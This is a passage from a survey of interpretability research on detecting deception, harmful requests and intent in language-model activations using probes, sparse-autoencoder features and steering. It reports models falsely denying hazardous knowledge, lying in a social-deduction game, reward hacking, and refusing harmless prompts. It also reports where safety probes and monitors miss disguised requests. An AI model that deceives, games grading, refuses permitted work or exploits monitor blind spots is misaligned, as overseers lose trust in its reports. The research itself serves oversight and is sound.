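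| Test dataset | Best training at the early layer | Best training at the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | No DolusChat | No DolusChat |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | Fabrication | Omission |
| Denying knowledge of the answer to a hazardous question | Omission | Omission |

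Training on all three kinds together never gave the best results. If the three shared a single direction, a mixture should help the probe find it, so this is some evidence against a shared direction. But Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, and they used only 1,000 DolusChat examples. Because the experiment varied the lies in training and kept the test datasets the same, it shows which examples are best for training a probe, but not whether probes catch omissions less often than fabrications.

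Moustafa and colleagues also compared ordinary activations with SAE features, using a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of Gemma 2 27B. A simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.67 on the Convincing Game with either input. On the other three datasets, the SAE features did equally well or slightly worse, and on denials of hazardous knowledge both fell below chance, at 0.35 for activations and 0.31 for features. The SAE kept most of the information the classifier could use, but separating the activations into features did not make lies easier to detect.

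### "I do not know the answer"

Denials of hazardous knowledge are the hardest of these cases to interpret. A model has to report whether it knows the answer to a question about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons. Separate tests have established which answers it knows. The model often falsely denies knowing an answer, and it often uses the same words when the denial is true.

Al Zami and colleagues began by asking how far wording alone would get a detector. In Llama's part of the dataset, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Imagine a detector that gives 1 to every denial and 0 to everything else. It fires on 89.9% of the lies and 6.75% of the honest answers. With only two possible scores, many pairs tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore

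$$\frac{1 + 0.899 - 0.0675}{2} = 0.916$$

This detector uses no activations and does not measure honesty, yet its reported score would look excellent. It would also classify every honest admission of ignorance as dishonest.

To remove this shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these 190 replies, 78 were lies and 112 were true. Any detector given only the reply must score 0.5 on this set.

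Al Zami and colleagues first tested directions built from role-play, a method Mahadik and Skapars had introduced earlier in 2026. The model played deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and honest ones, such as a fact checker, and the direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Al Zami's team added ten characters, including an expert who denies having any expertise and a novice who really has none. At the middle layer of Llama, the resulting direction averaged 0.899 over the five datasets, compared with 0.778 for the probe trained on instruction pairs.

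On the 190 identical replies, the role-play directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, no better than some random directions. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies, and the top 2.5% scored above 0.733. A random direction can score well above guessing because the replies follow different questions, and the questions affect the activations. If the model can answer more questions about viruses than about hacking, for example, any direction that responds to viruses will seem to detect lies.

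The direction built only from the new characters shows what had gone wrong, because it detected denials even though it came from contrasting liars with honest speakers. On the full dataset, it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

#### A direction for knowledge

A false "I do not know" differs from a true one only in what the speaker knows, so Al Zami and colleagues built a direction for knowledge instead. They used 60 questions that the model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question they supplied the same two versions of "I don't know" as the model's reply, so the method uses no lies that the model wrote. They then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones.

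These are the results on identical replies, or the closest equivalent, for four models:

| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper edge of the range for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction clearly beats random ones on Mistral, where there were 494 lies and 729 honest denials. The evidence on Llama is a little weaker, because the 95% interval for 0.793 (0.728 to 0.852) just includes the random level. The margin on Qwen is narrow. The direction fails on Gemma, but 34 lies are too few for that result to be conclusive.

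Al Zami and colleagues say that this result is consistent with a direction that tracks the model's knowledge, but does not establish it. The lies and the honest denials still follow different questions, so a difference in topic could explain part of the result. The training and test questions also differ, because nobody could answer the unanswerable ones, whereas the hazardous ones have answers that the model lacks. The ordinary probe built from instruction pairs did about as well on Llama's identical replies, at 0.779.

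On the full Llama dataset, the knowledge direction scored 0.865, but only 0.349 after the researchers removed the part of it that responds to the wording of a denial. A detector of knowledge alone should do badly on this dataset, because nearly all the honest answers come from a model that knows the answer and admits it, so they would score as high as the lies. Detecting this kind of lie requires combining what the model knows with what it says, just as detecting an insincere yes or no requires both the answer and the belief.

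On Llama, the sum of the knowledge and role-play directions scored 0.787 on the identical replies and averaged 0.906 over the five datasets, about the same average as the role-play direction alone. But at a strict threshold, set to flag only 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the sum caught 38% of the lies, compared with 47% for the role-play direction. None of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested at this threshold caught half of the lies on any model.

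### SAE features labelled "deception"

A developer might hope to skip all this by finding a feature already labeled "deception". DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Secret Agenda*, using an invented transcript of a party game like Secret Hitler. The model is the secret leader of one team, the other players demand to know which side it is on, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models given the transcript lied at least once.

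The researchers then checked the features of a Gemma model during such lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of them. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably.

The labels suggest a reason, since they usually come from the texts that activate a feature most, and texts about betrayal or misinformation mention deception openly. A model's false statement, such as "I am a Liberal", doesn't mention deception. The features could therefore be good at detecting text about deception but miss deceptive statements, just as a feature for articles about burglary might not fire on a burglar's alibi. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they ran only 2 to 30 trials per model.

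The features of two Llama models did better on a second task, where they separated prompts that led to insider trading from prompts that the model refused. This separation did not rely on the features' labels, but the features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Financial trading transactions". These features probably track whether the model trades or refuses, and a model can trade illegally while being completely open about it.

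Some features change when a model lies. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told two models to judge factual statements honestly, neutrally or dishonestly. Without using labels, they looked for the features whose average activity changed most between the honest and dishonest conditions. Several features changed consistently, mainly in the early and middle layers, while the honest and neutral conditions stayed close together. But the dishonest prompt included the words "dishonest" and "must always be deceptive" to describe the model, so some of these features may respond to the instruction and not activate in a game where nobody tells the model to lie.

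Cundy and Gleave trained a classifier on 1,598 features of Llama 3.1 8B whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" or "deceit", using each feature's highest, lowest and average activity over a response. On DolusChat, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.903, meaning that it ranked a random deceptive response above a random truthful one about 90% of the time. A classifier trained on the raw activations reached 0.993. The raw activations were still much better with only 300 labelled examples, although features might be expected to help most when examples are scarce.

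The score of 0.903 is good evidence that the features jointly carry information about these lies, but weaker evidence that their labels are right. Training can find a useful pattern in a large set of features even if no single one detects deception, and Cundy and Gleave compared the set with raw activations, not with 1,598 features chosen at random. Even the better detector had to flag over 10% of truthful responses to catch more than 99% of the lies, though it caught most of them while flagging as few as 0.1%. If a model lies in one response out of 1,000, a 10% false-alarm rate means about 100 false alarms for every lie caught.

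### Turning the features up and down

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying. Using an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, they found more than 100 features with labels related to deception and turned them down as far as their tool allowed. The teams in this version were Snails and Slugs, and the model still said "I am a Snail" when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning the features up did not stop the lying either. Turning down a feature for bananas with the same tool could keep the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked on at least one concept.

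This is a useful warning for anyone who plans to make a model honest by turning down a feature with the right label. But it is weak evidence about what the features represent, because steering can fail for several reasons:

- The feature may already be silent. Turning down a feature that doesn't fire during a lie may change little, as with a "bird" feature that never fired on penguins.
- It may register deception without causing it. A smoke alarm detects fires, but removing its battery doesn't put them out.
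- Other features may carry the same information. If deception is spread over many features, the model can do without one of them.
- The change may be too weak, or at the wrong layer. A stronger push might work, or might only make the model incoherent, as DeLeeuw and colleagues saw when they changed features for the model's identity.

To tell these apart, a researcher has to measure whether the feature activates on lies and not on matched honest answers. This test shows whether the feature detects lies, regardless of whether steering with it can prevent them.

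Successful steering results can also mislead. Al Zami and colleagues added their role-play direction to Llama's activations in 27 scenarios where the model had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. Its average disclosure of the fact fell from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two random directions had no such effect. But the model's answers also took on the manner of the spin doctors and gatekeepers it had played, so the direction may have worked by changing its style. On the identical replies, where style could not help, the same direction had done no better than the best random ones.

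## Harm

Whether a request is harmful depends mostly on what would happen if someone fulfilled it, while whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. People also disagree about which consequences count as harm.

### What people count as harm

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argued in 2018 that people judge harm by comparing an act with a template, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. The better the match, the more harmful the act seems. A man who threatens a child with a knife fits every part of the template. Other acts fit it less well but can still do a lot of harm. A landlord who forgets to have a boiler checked does not intend to poison the tenants, and a bystander who fails to call an ambulance did not cause the injury. A fund's customers may hardly notice a yearly fee of 1% that its managers hid on purpose, even though it leaves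 them with about a quarter less after thirty years.

What counts as harm also changes over time. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists' concepts of harm, such as abuse, bullying and trauma, had widened over several decades to include new kinds of cases and milder ones. He called this concept creep. "Abuse" once meant mainly physical and sexual abuse, and later came to include emotional abuse and neglect, a harm by omission. Two datasets could therefore label the same request differently because one uses a wider definition, without either containing a mistake.

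Most researchers who test harm detectors use the labels that come with public datasets. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection that sorts harmful questions into 55 categories, including weapons, racial hate and tax planning. Few people would name tax planning as an example of harm, though bad advice about it can cost someone a lot of money.

People also disagree about individual cases. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model judged 1,050 pairs, each made up of a request and its response. One person marked 161 pairs harmful and the other marked 103. All three agreed on 90% of the pairs, but that figure includes the many pairs that none of them thought harmful.

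Some standards for harm labels don't depend on where the concept's boundary lies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes that ratings of harm should rise when a request targets more vulnerable people, as Schein and Gray's template would predict, and fall when the person asking states a safety purpose. The ratings should stay the same when only the wording changes, and so should a harm detector's output.

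### Requests that look better or worse than they are

A fair test of a harm detector needs harmless requests that look harmful and harmful ones that don't, because a detector that responds to violent vocabulary will get both wrong. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is a question about stopping a computer program, while a polite request for a letter that hides a fund's fees from pensioners is harmful but contains no alarming words.

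Such a test can also separate harm from things that often accompany it. A feature labelled "harmful request" might really respond to dangerous topics, to a hostile tone, or to the model's own decision to refuse:

| What the feature responds to | Polite request for a letter that hides fees from pensioners | Question about how hospitals detect a poison | Insult aimed at a printer |
|---|---|---|---|
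| Harm | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Dangerous topics | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Hostile tone | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Refusal | Depends on whether the model refuses | Depends on whether the model refuses | Depends on whether the model refuses |

Language models themselves sometimes refuse harmless prompts, which researchers call exaggerated refusal. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) gave 15 open models 638 harmless prompts, many of them from benchmarks of this kind. Each model refused between 23 and 123 of them, or 4% to 19%. Qwen3-8B, for example, declined to write a plan to "assassinate procrastination", and then offered a plan to overcome it. Each model also refused between 48% and 83% of 410 harmful prompts.

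These counts are approximate because the researchers identified refusals by searching the replies for standard phrases. A refusal worded differently would count as an answer.

### Probes that learned the wording

A probe can be accurate on familiar prompts but fail when the wording changes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish a set of harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The probes correctly classified about 99% of held-out prompts from the same datasets, but recognised only between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar sets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

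AdvBench consists of direct instructions to do something harmful, which most people would consider typical harmful requests. The misses occurred because the probes had learned how the harmful questions in their training data were phrased, and had little to do with atypical harm.

Wang and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests from two of the datasets, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The requests were harmless both before and after rephrasing, so the original phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

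The probes also misclassified 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts as harmful. When the researchers asked the same models directly whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on both harmful and harmless datasets. The probes therefore failed to capture a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that the models could make.

### SAE features and plain probes

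An SAE feature might avoid this problem, since nobody trains it on a particular set of harmful questions. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features would recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts better than an ordinary probe would. They expected the SAE features to do better, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

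The experiment used activations from Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts, with harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The training prompts also included disguised harmful requests, and harmless tasks that contained harmful text, such as counting the words in a harmful request. The label depended on the request, so a harmful prompt was labeled harmful even if the model complied. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new disguises and new harmless tasks.

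The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not properly separate even the training examples. A classifier with about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

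The SAE discarded relevant information, which was part of the problem. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations had an AUROC only about 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only familiar prompts would hardly notice the loss.

Smith and colleagues consider several reasons why no single feature captured harmful intent. The model may not represent it as one concept, or the SAE may have failed to learn it. The concept may also be fuzzy and depend on the values of whoever chose the labels, although Smith and colleagues point out that an ordinary probe should then have performed poorly too.

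Different training data may explain why the near-perfect probe seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. Smith and colleagues included harmless tasks with harmful text in them, and removed differences in formatting between the datasets. They found one of these differences through an SAE feature for question marks, which separated the two classes well because only the harmless set contained questions. Their unfamiliar harmful requests came from AdvBench, so the score of 0.999 shows that the probe could handle new wording, but is little evidence that it could detect hidden fees or negligence.

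*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on a wide variety of concepts. On average, the SAE probes did worse in every setting, including when data were scarce or labels were wrong. They did better on some datasets, but adding them to the standard methods brought no consistent gain. According to Smith and colleagues, these SAE probes did better on simple concepts for which one feature was highly relevant than on subtler concepts. Harm is probably one of the subtler concepts, because it has many loosely related kinds.

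### Harm and refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in chat models that controls whether they refuse, and other researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness. Refusal and harmfulness are hard to tell apart on most prompts, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues used models' mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. They collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and read its activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the reply. When the model had answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but just before the reply they resembled those for other requests that it had answered.

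Zhao and colleagues then asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the models' answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is better evidence than the resemblance alone, since it shows that the two directions affect the model differently.

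Mishra and colleagues repeated part of this work on their 15 models, with a test that uses disagreements between models. For two models A and B, they took the prompts that one had refused and the other had answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which a score from A's activations picks out the prompts that A refused, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. The test statistic is

$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

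If both scores depend only on the request, and in the same way, $\Pi$ is 0. In that case, if A's score ranks the prompts that A refused higher 60% of the time, B's score ranks the prompts that B refused higher only 40% of the time, because B refused the prompts that A answered. If each score follows its own model's decisions, both AUROCs are high and $\Pi$ is positive. $\Pi$ was 0.45 for the probability that a model's reply would open with a refusal, which is a direct measure of the model's plan to refuse.

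For Latent Guard, a harm detector that Zhao and colleagues built from their finding, $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. So the earlier position mostly reflects a judgement of the request, as they said, and the later one contains much more information about the model's decision.

One harmless prompt shows the difference between the detector at the end of the request and the one just before the reply. The prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" that the writer could "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, but the detector at the end of the request flagged it, presumably because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B wrongly refused it, and only the detector just before the reply made the same mistake by flagging it.

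The judgement at the end of the request was also rather shallow. Mishra and colleagues collected 2,248 requests whose wording suggested the wrong answer, such as harmless instructions with a violent word added. Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.65 on them, compared with 0.75 for a classifier trained on the same examples that only counted words and phrases. An ordinary linear probe reached 0.81, about the same as the best classifier that used only the text. At the same false-alarm rate as the models' own refusals, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests, while the refusals caught 32%. Latent Guard caught 44% when it read the activations just before the reply, but by then it was largely tracking the refusal.

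Adding training examples reduced misses on requests with simple wording changes, but not on requests that came with a justification. Some misses were therefore due to unfamiliar wording. The others are harder to classify, because a stated reason can legitimately change whether a request is harmful.

A high score on harm benchmarks cannot show whether a direction represents harm or refusal. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) built a harm direction from activations on the words of the request and a refusal direction from activations just before the reply. Although the two directions were about 73° apart, each separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.91, even on the activations used to build the other.

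Llorente-Saguer's harm direction also worked in models altered to stop refusing, with AUROCs within 0.003 of those in the original models, which is good evidence that the direction does not depend on refusal. Conversely, *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports a probe that predicted how a Llama model would respond. Its AUROC was 0.973 even when every request was harmful, so it must have detected something other than harmfulness.

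### Harm and dangerous topics

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes could tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic, such as a poisoner's and a pharmacist's questions about the same drug. It used 450 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request that matched in topic and form. Schwarz generated the pairs with language models and labelled them by hand. A request counted as harmful if fulfilling it would materially help someone do harm, so dangerous vocabulary alone was not enough. Labels later produced by another language model matched 94% of Schwarz's.

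Schwarz built a direction for each of five models from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 ordinary instructions. The directions had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on AdvBench and XSTest, but between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 matched pairs.

The directions were even less reliable for deciding which requests to flag. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of AdvBench-style requests. At these thresholds, the directions caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 58 of the 70 pairs, yet 69 of the 70 harmless requests were above the threshold. The direction contained some information about harm, but responded more strongly to the topic.

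The same directions flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 40% to 80% for the directions Wang and colleagues tested. A filter with a low rate on XSTest can still block nearly all legitimate work on a dangerous subject, because analysing malware involves the dangerous subject itself, while killing a Python process shares little more than the verb with violence.

Other kinds of classifier trained on the same examples had the opposite fault, catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests in the pairs while flagging no more than 21% of the harmless ones. Probes trained on the matched pairs did much better, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs in the three models tested and at least 0.93 on the two larger sets of new pairs. The activations therefore contain the distinction, but a probe needs suitable training examples to detect it. Text-only classifiers also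 did well after training on matched pairs, so some of the improvement may come from wording that the pairs have in common.

### From one kind of harm to another

If a model represents harm in general, a probe trained on some kinds of harm should recognise others. Shah and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their 55 categories on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the probes' directions were nearly the same. At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. This looks like a general direction for harm, shared by categories as different as weapons and tax planning.

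But every probe used ordinary Alpaca instructions as its harmless examples, so anything that distinguished the harmful dataset from Alpaca would have appeared in all 55 directions, as the question marks did for Smith and colleagues. In other text, the weapons probe's highest-scoring words included "terrorism", but also "Halifax" and "the". When Shah and colleagues combined the probes and tested them on HarmBench and school maths problems, accuracy averaged 0.65, compared with 0.90 on the original data and 0.5 for guessing.

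There is better evidence that models use some of the same weights to produce different types of harmful text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that disabling the weights a model used for one type of harmful output also reduced other types, which the researchers had excluded when choosing the weights. However, recognising a harmful request is a different task from producing harmful text, so a probe for harmful requests may not benefit from this overlap.

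A probe can perform better on new datasets without tracking harm more closely. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested probes on 13 benchmarks, leaving each one out of training in turn. They added an instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify it, and read the activations at that instruction. This raised the average AUROC by up to 0.04. The probes ranked prompts no better when the instruction asked the model to choose between "malicious" and "benign" than when it asked for "A" or "B" without explaining the letters. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

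None of these experiments compares typical with atypical harm. Researchers could do so by asking people to rate how good an example of harm each request is, training a probe on the best examples, and testing it on several wordings of requests that involve hidden fees, negligence or omissions. If the probe missed every wording of a request, the likely cause would be the kind of harm. If it missed only some, the cause would be the phrasing or the sort of inconsistency that the sensitivity measure detects in SAE features.

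### Probes in deployed systems

Companies that run probes on live traffic usually choose a narrower target than harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes Google uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attack requests, along with harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened.

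The probe that the team selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless security requests. It missed 8.6% of the short attack requests and 42% of those that another model had disguised. Disguising the requests did not change what they asked for, so the extra misses came from the presentation. On the same requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of the harmless security requests and missed 21% of the disguised attacks. When Flash classified the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain, the overall error was lower than with either alone.

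The threshold also depends on how heavily the team weighted each kind of mistake: 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security requests. With other weights, the same probe would classify a different set of requests as cyberattacks.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) describes a probe that scores every token as a model works. It replaces the usual linear probe with a small network that reads the activations in sequence, and its training data include long records of models carrying out tasks. The paper still lists the boundary between legitimate defence and forbidden attack as one of three main obstacles to using such probes. Better training examples can only partly solve this problem, because searching a company's network for weaknesses can be a normal job or a crime, depending on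 whether the company hired the person doing it. As Schwarz points out, a probe has no independent way to check who has permission.

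## Intent

A request for help finding weaknesses in a network can read the same whether the person plans to fix or exploit them. A feature labelled "intent" therefore has to respond to something the text often leaves unstated. Even when the text states everything, people disagree about what counts as intentional.

### What people count as intentional

In 1997, Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe asked people what it means to do something intentionally. People mentioned wanting an outcome, believing the action will bring it about, intending to act, and being aware of acting. When they judged particular cases, they also required skill, so they didn't count a beginner's lucky bullseye as intentional. People agreed closely about which actions were intentional, whether or not the researchers had given them a definition. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues,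 2022) repeated this part with groups of 46 and 817 people and found the same.

All five components concern the person's state of mind or ability. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, showed that people's judgments of intent also depend on whether a side effect is harmful or helpful. In one story, a company's chairman hears that a new program will raise profits but also harm the environment. He wants the profits, doesn't care about the environment and approves the program, which then does the expected harm. The other story is the same except that the program helps the environment. Knobe gave one of the stories to each of 78 people in a Manhattan park. Of those who read the first, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of the others said he helped it intentionally.

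Another 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill and cares only about capturing it. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% called that effect intentional, compared with 30% when it took them out of the line of fire.

The list of components doesn't distinguish the two chairmen, because both foresaw the side effect and neither wanted it. The cases differ in whether the side effect is bad. Across the two experiments, people rated blame at an average of 4.8 out of 6 in the harmful stories and praise at 1.4 out of 6 in the helpful ones. Knobe suggested that this difference may explain why people judged intent differently.

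Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, list replications with other stories, languages and groups of people. The effect is well established, but its explanation is still disputed. One rival account holds that people don't think the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and say he did only because denying it would seem to excuse the harm. In 2021, Lindauer and Southwood appeared to confirm this when they found that people tended to agree with a statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserves blame.

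Sytsma and colleagues doubted that this agreement showed what people thought about intent. They had 54 people rate whether the chairman was to blame before rating whether the harm was intentional. If people call the harm intentional only to express blame, they should have stopped calling it intentional once they could express blame another way. But no one who blamed the chairman denied that the harm was intentional.

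In another of their studies, 50 people rated several combined statements. Half agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and deserves blame, and that the chairman did not harm it intentionally but deserves blame. This may be because "intentionally" has two readings. The narrow one requires wanting the outcome or choosing it as a means, while the wide one requires only doing something knowingly and deserving blame for it.

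The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed an explanation in 2008 that doesn't involve morality. People may see the harm as a downside that the chairman accepts in return for profit, and think that people bring about such downsides intentionally. Someone who wants a drink and doesn't care that the price has gone up by a dollar still pays the extra dollar intentionally.

The form of the word also matters. In *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, Knobe and Burra report that people apply "intention" based on someone's state of mind, but apply "intentionally" based partly on whether the behaviour is morally good or bad.

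A feature that fires only when someone wants an outcome will not fire on either chairman, even though 82% called the harm intentional. If it instead fires whenever someone foresees an outcome, it will fire on both, including the help that 77% said was not intentional. To match the majority on both stories, a feature would have to respond to whether the outcome is bad. On the narrow reading, firing on the harmful story would then be a false positive, so a researcher has to choose a reading before calculating the feature's precision or recall.

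A language model could easily end up in the chairman's position. If users give higher ratings to confident answers, training may teach a model to leave out expressions of uncertainty, and misleading users would be a side effect. On the narrow reading, such a model has no intent to deceive, even if its activations contain the information that users will be misled.

### Whose intent?

Suppose a novelist asks a model for a scene in which a nurse plans to poison a patient. The nurse intends to kill someone, the novelist intends to finish a book, and the model, if it intends anything, intends to write the scene. A feature labelled "intent to harm" might fire because of the nurse's intent. To test this, a researcher could keep the scene and replace the novelist with a hospital worker who wants a poisoning method that nobody would notice. Only the user's intent would change, so a feature that tracks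 the nurse's intent should respond equally to both versions.

#### The user

Research on harmful requests comes closest to measuring the user's aim, especially when it uses activations from the end of the request, which don't yet contain much information about whether the model will refuse. But a request reveals only part of what a user wants.

A newer method can find what a model has inferred about a user without a probe for each trait. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error:

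$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{h}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The trained pairs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Each description is written for one activation, whereas an SAE feature has the same label wherever it fires.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. The case concerns who the user is, but an inference about what the user wants could be found in the same way.

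#### A character

In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama 3 70B keeps track of what characters believe. They used short stories in which two characters each fill a container, such as one with beer and the other with coffee. Each character may or may not see what the other does. The researchers swapped activations between stories and found that the model marks characters, containers and contents by their order in the story, then uses these marks to look up what a particular character believes. A single feature for "belief" would therefore not show which character holds the belief. The same may be true of aims, which the study did not test.

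Directions can also activate outside the stories they were derived from, as Anthropic's "afraid" direction did when a user described a dangerous overdose. That activation alone doesn't show whether the direction tracked the user's fear, the model's reaction or danger.

#### The model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a small example of what could be called the model's own aim. They gave Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, descriptions of its activations included "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words such as "carrots", turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common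 endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, but it is better evidence of a plan than a description alone, because changing the supposed plan changed what the model did.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is about a more worrying aim, reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by gaming the grading instead of doing the task. Goodfire found a signal in models' activations that accompanies this behaviour, and built probes to detect the behaviour as it happens. The signal may help cause the cheating, or it may only indicate that a shortcut is available or against the rules. Cases where a model notices a shortcut but doesn't take it would help distinguish these explanations.

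### Instruction, role or style

Most attempts to detect a model's own intent concern deception, and many use probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Such a probe might detect an intent to deceive, but it might also detect the instruction itself, the role the model has been given, or that role's style of speaking.

These possibilities lead to different predictions:

| What the probe detects | Model deceives without being told to | Model is told to deceive but answers honestly | Model writes a liar's lines for a play | Model answers honestly in the manner of a spin doctor |
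|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to deceive | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Instruction to deceive | Silent | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Role of a deceiver | Silent | Fires if the instruction assigns the role | Fires | Fires if the model has been given the role |
| Evasive style | Fires only if the answer is evasive | Silent | Fires only if the lines are evasive | Fires |

Earlier results give some support to each alternative. Some of the features Long and colleagues found may respond to the instruction. The original probe's false alarms on fiction and role-play are consistent with it responding to roles. Al Zami and colleagues' role-play direction changed a model's style as well as its openness.

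The original probe detected hidden insider trading well at one layer, even though nobody had asked for that deception. A probe that detected only the instruction would have missed it completely. A probe may well respond to a mixture of all four.

### Deceiving on request and unprompted

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds directly in Llama 3.1 70B. Every scenario gave the model a fact, followed by a user's question about it. The instructed scenarios also included an order to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit. In one such scenario, a delivery vehicle has needed remote help, and the user asks whether it completed the delivery by itself.

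The spontaneous scenarios replaced the order with an incentive. In one, the model compiles a factory's safety logs. A faulty machine guard has injured a worker, and reporting it will bring heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. Luikham used GPT-4.1 mini to classify each answer as honest, a fabrication or an omission.

#### Detecting deception

Luikham trained probes on each kind of deception and tested them on both. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of honest and deceptive answers that a probe classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5:

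| Deception in training | Deception in the test | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
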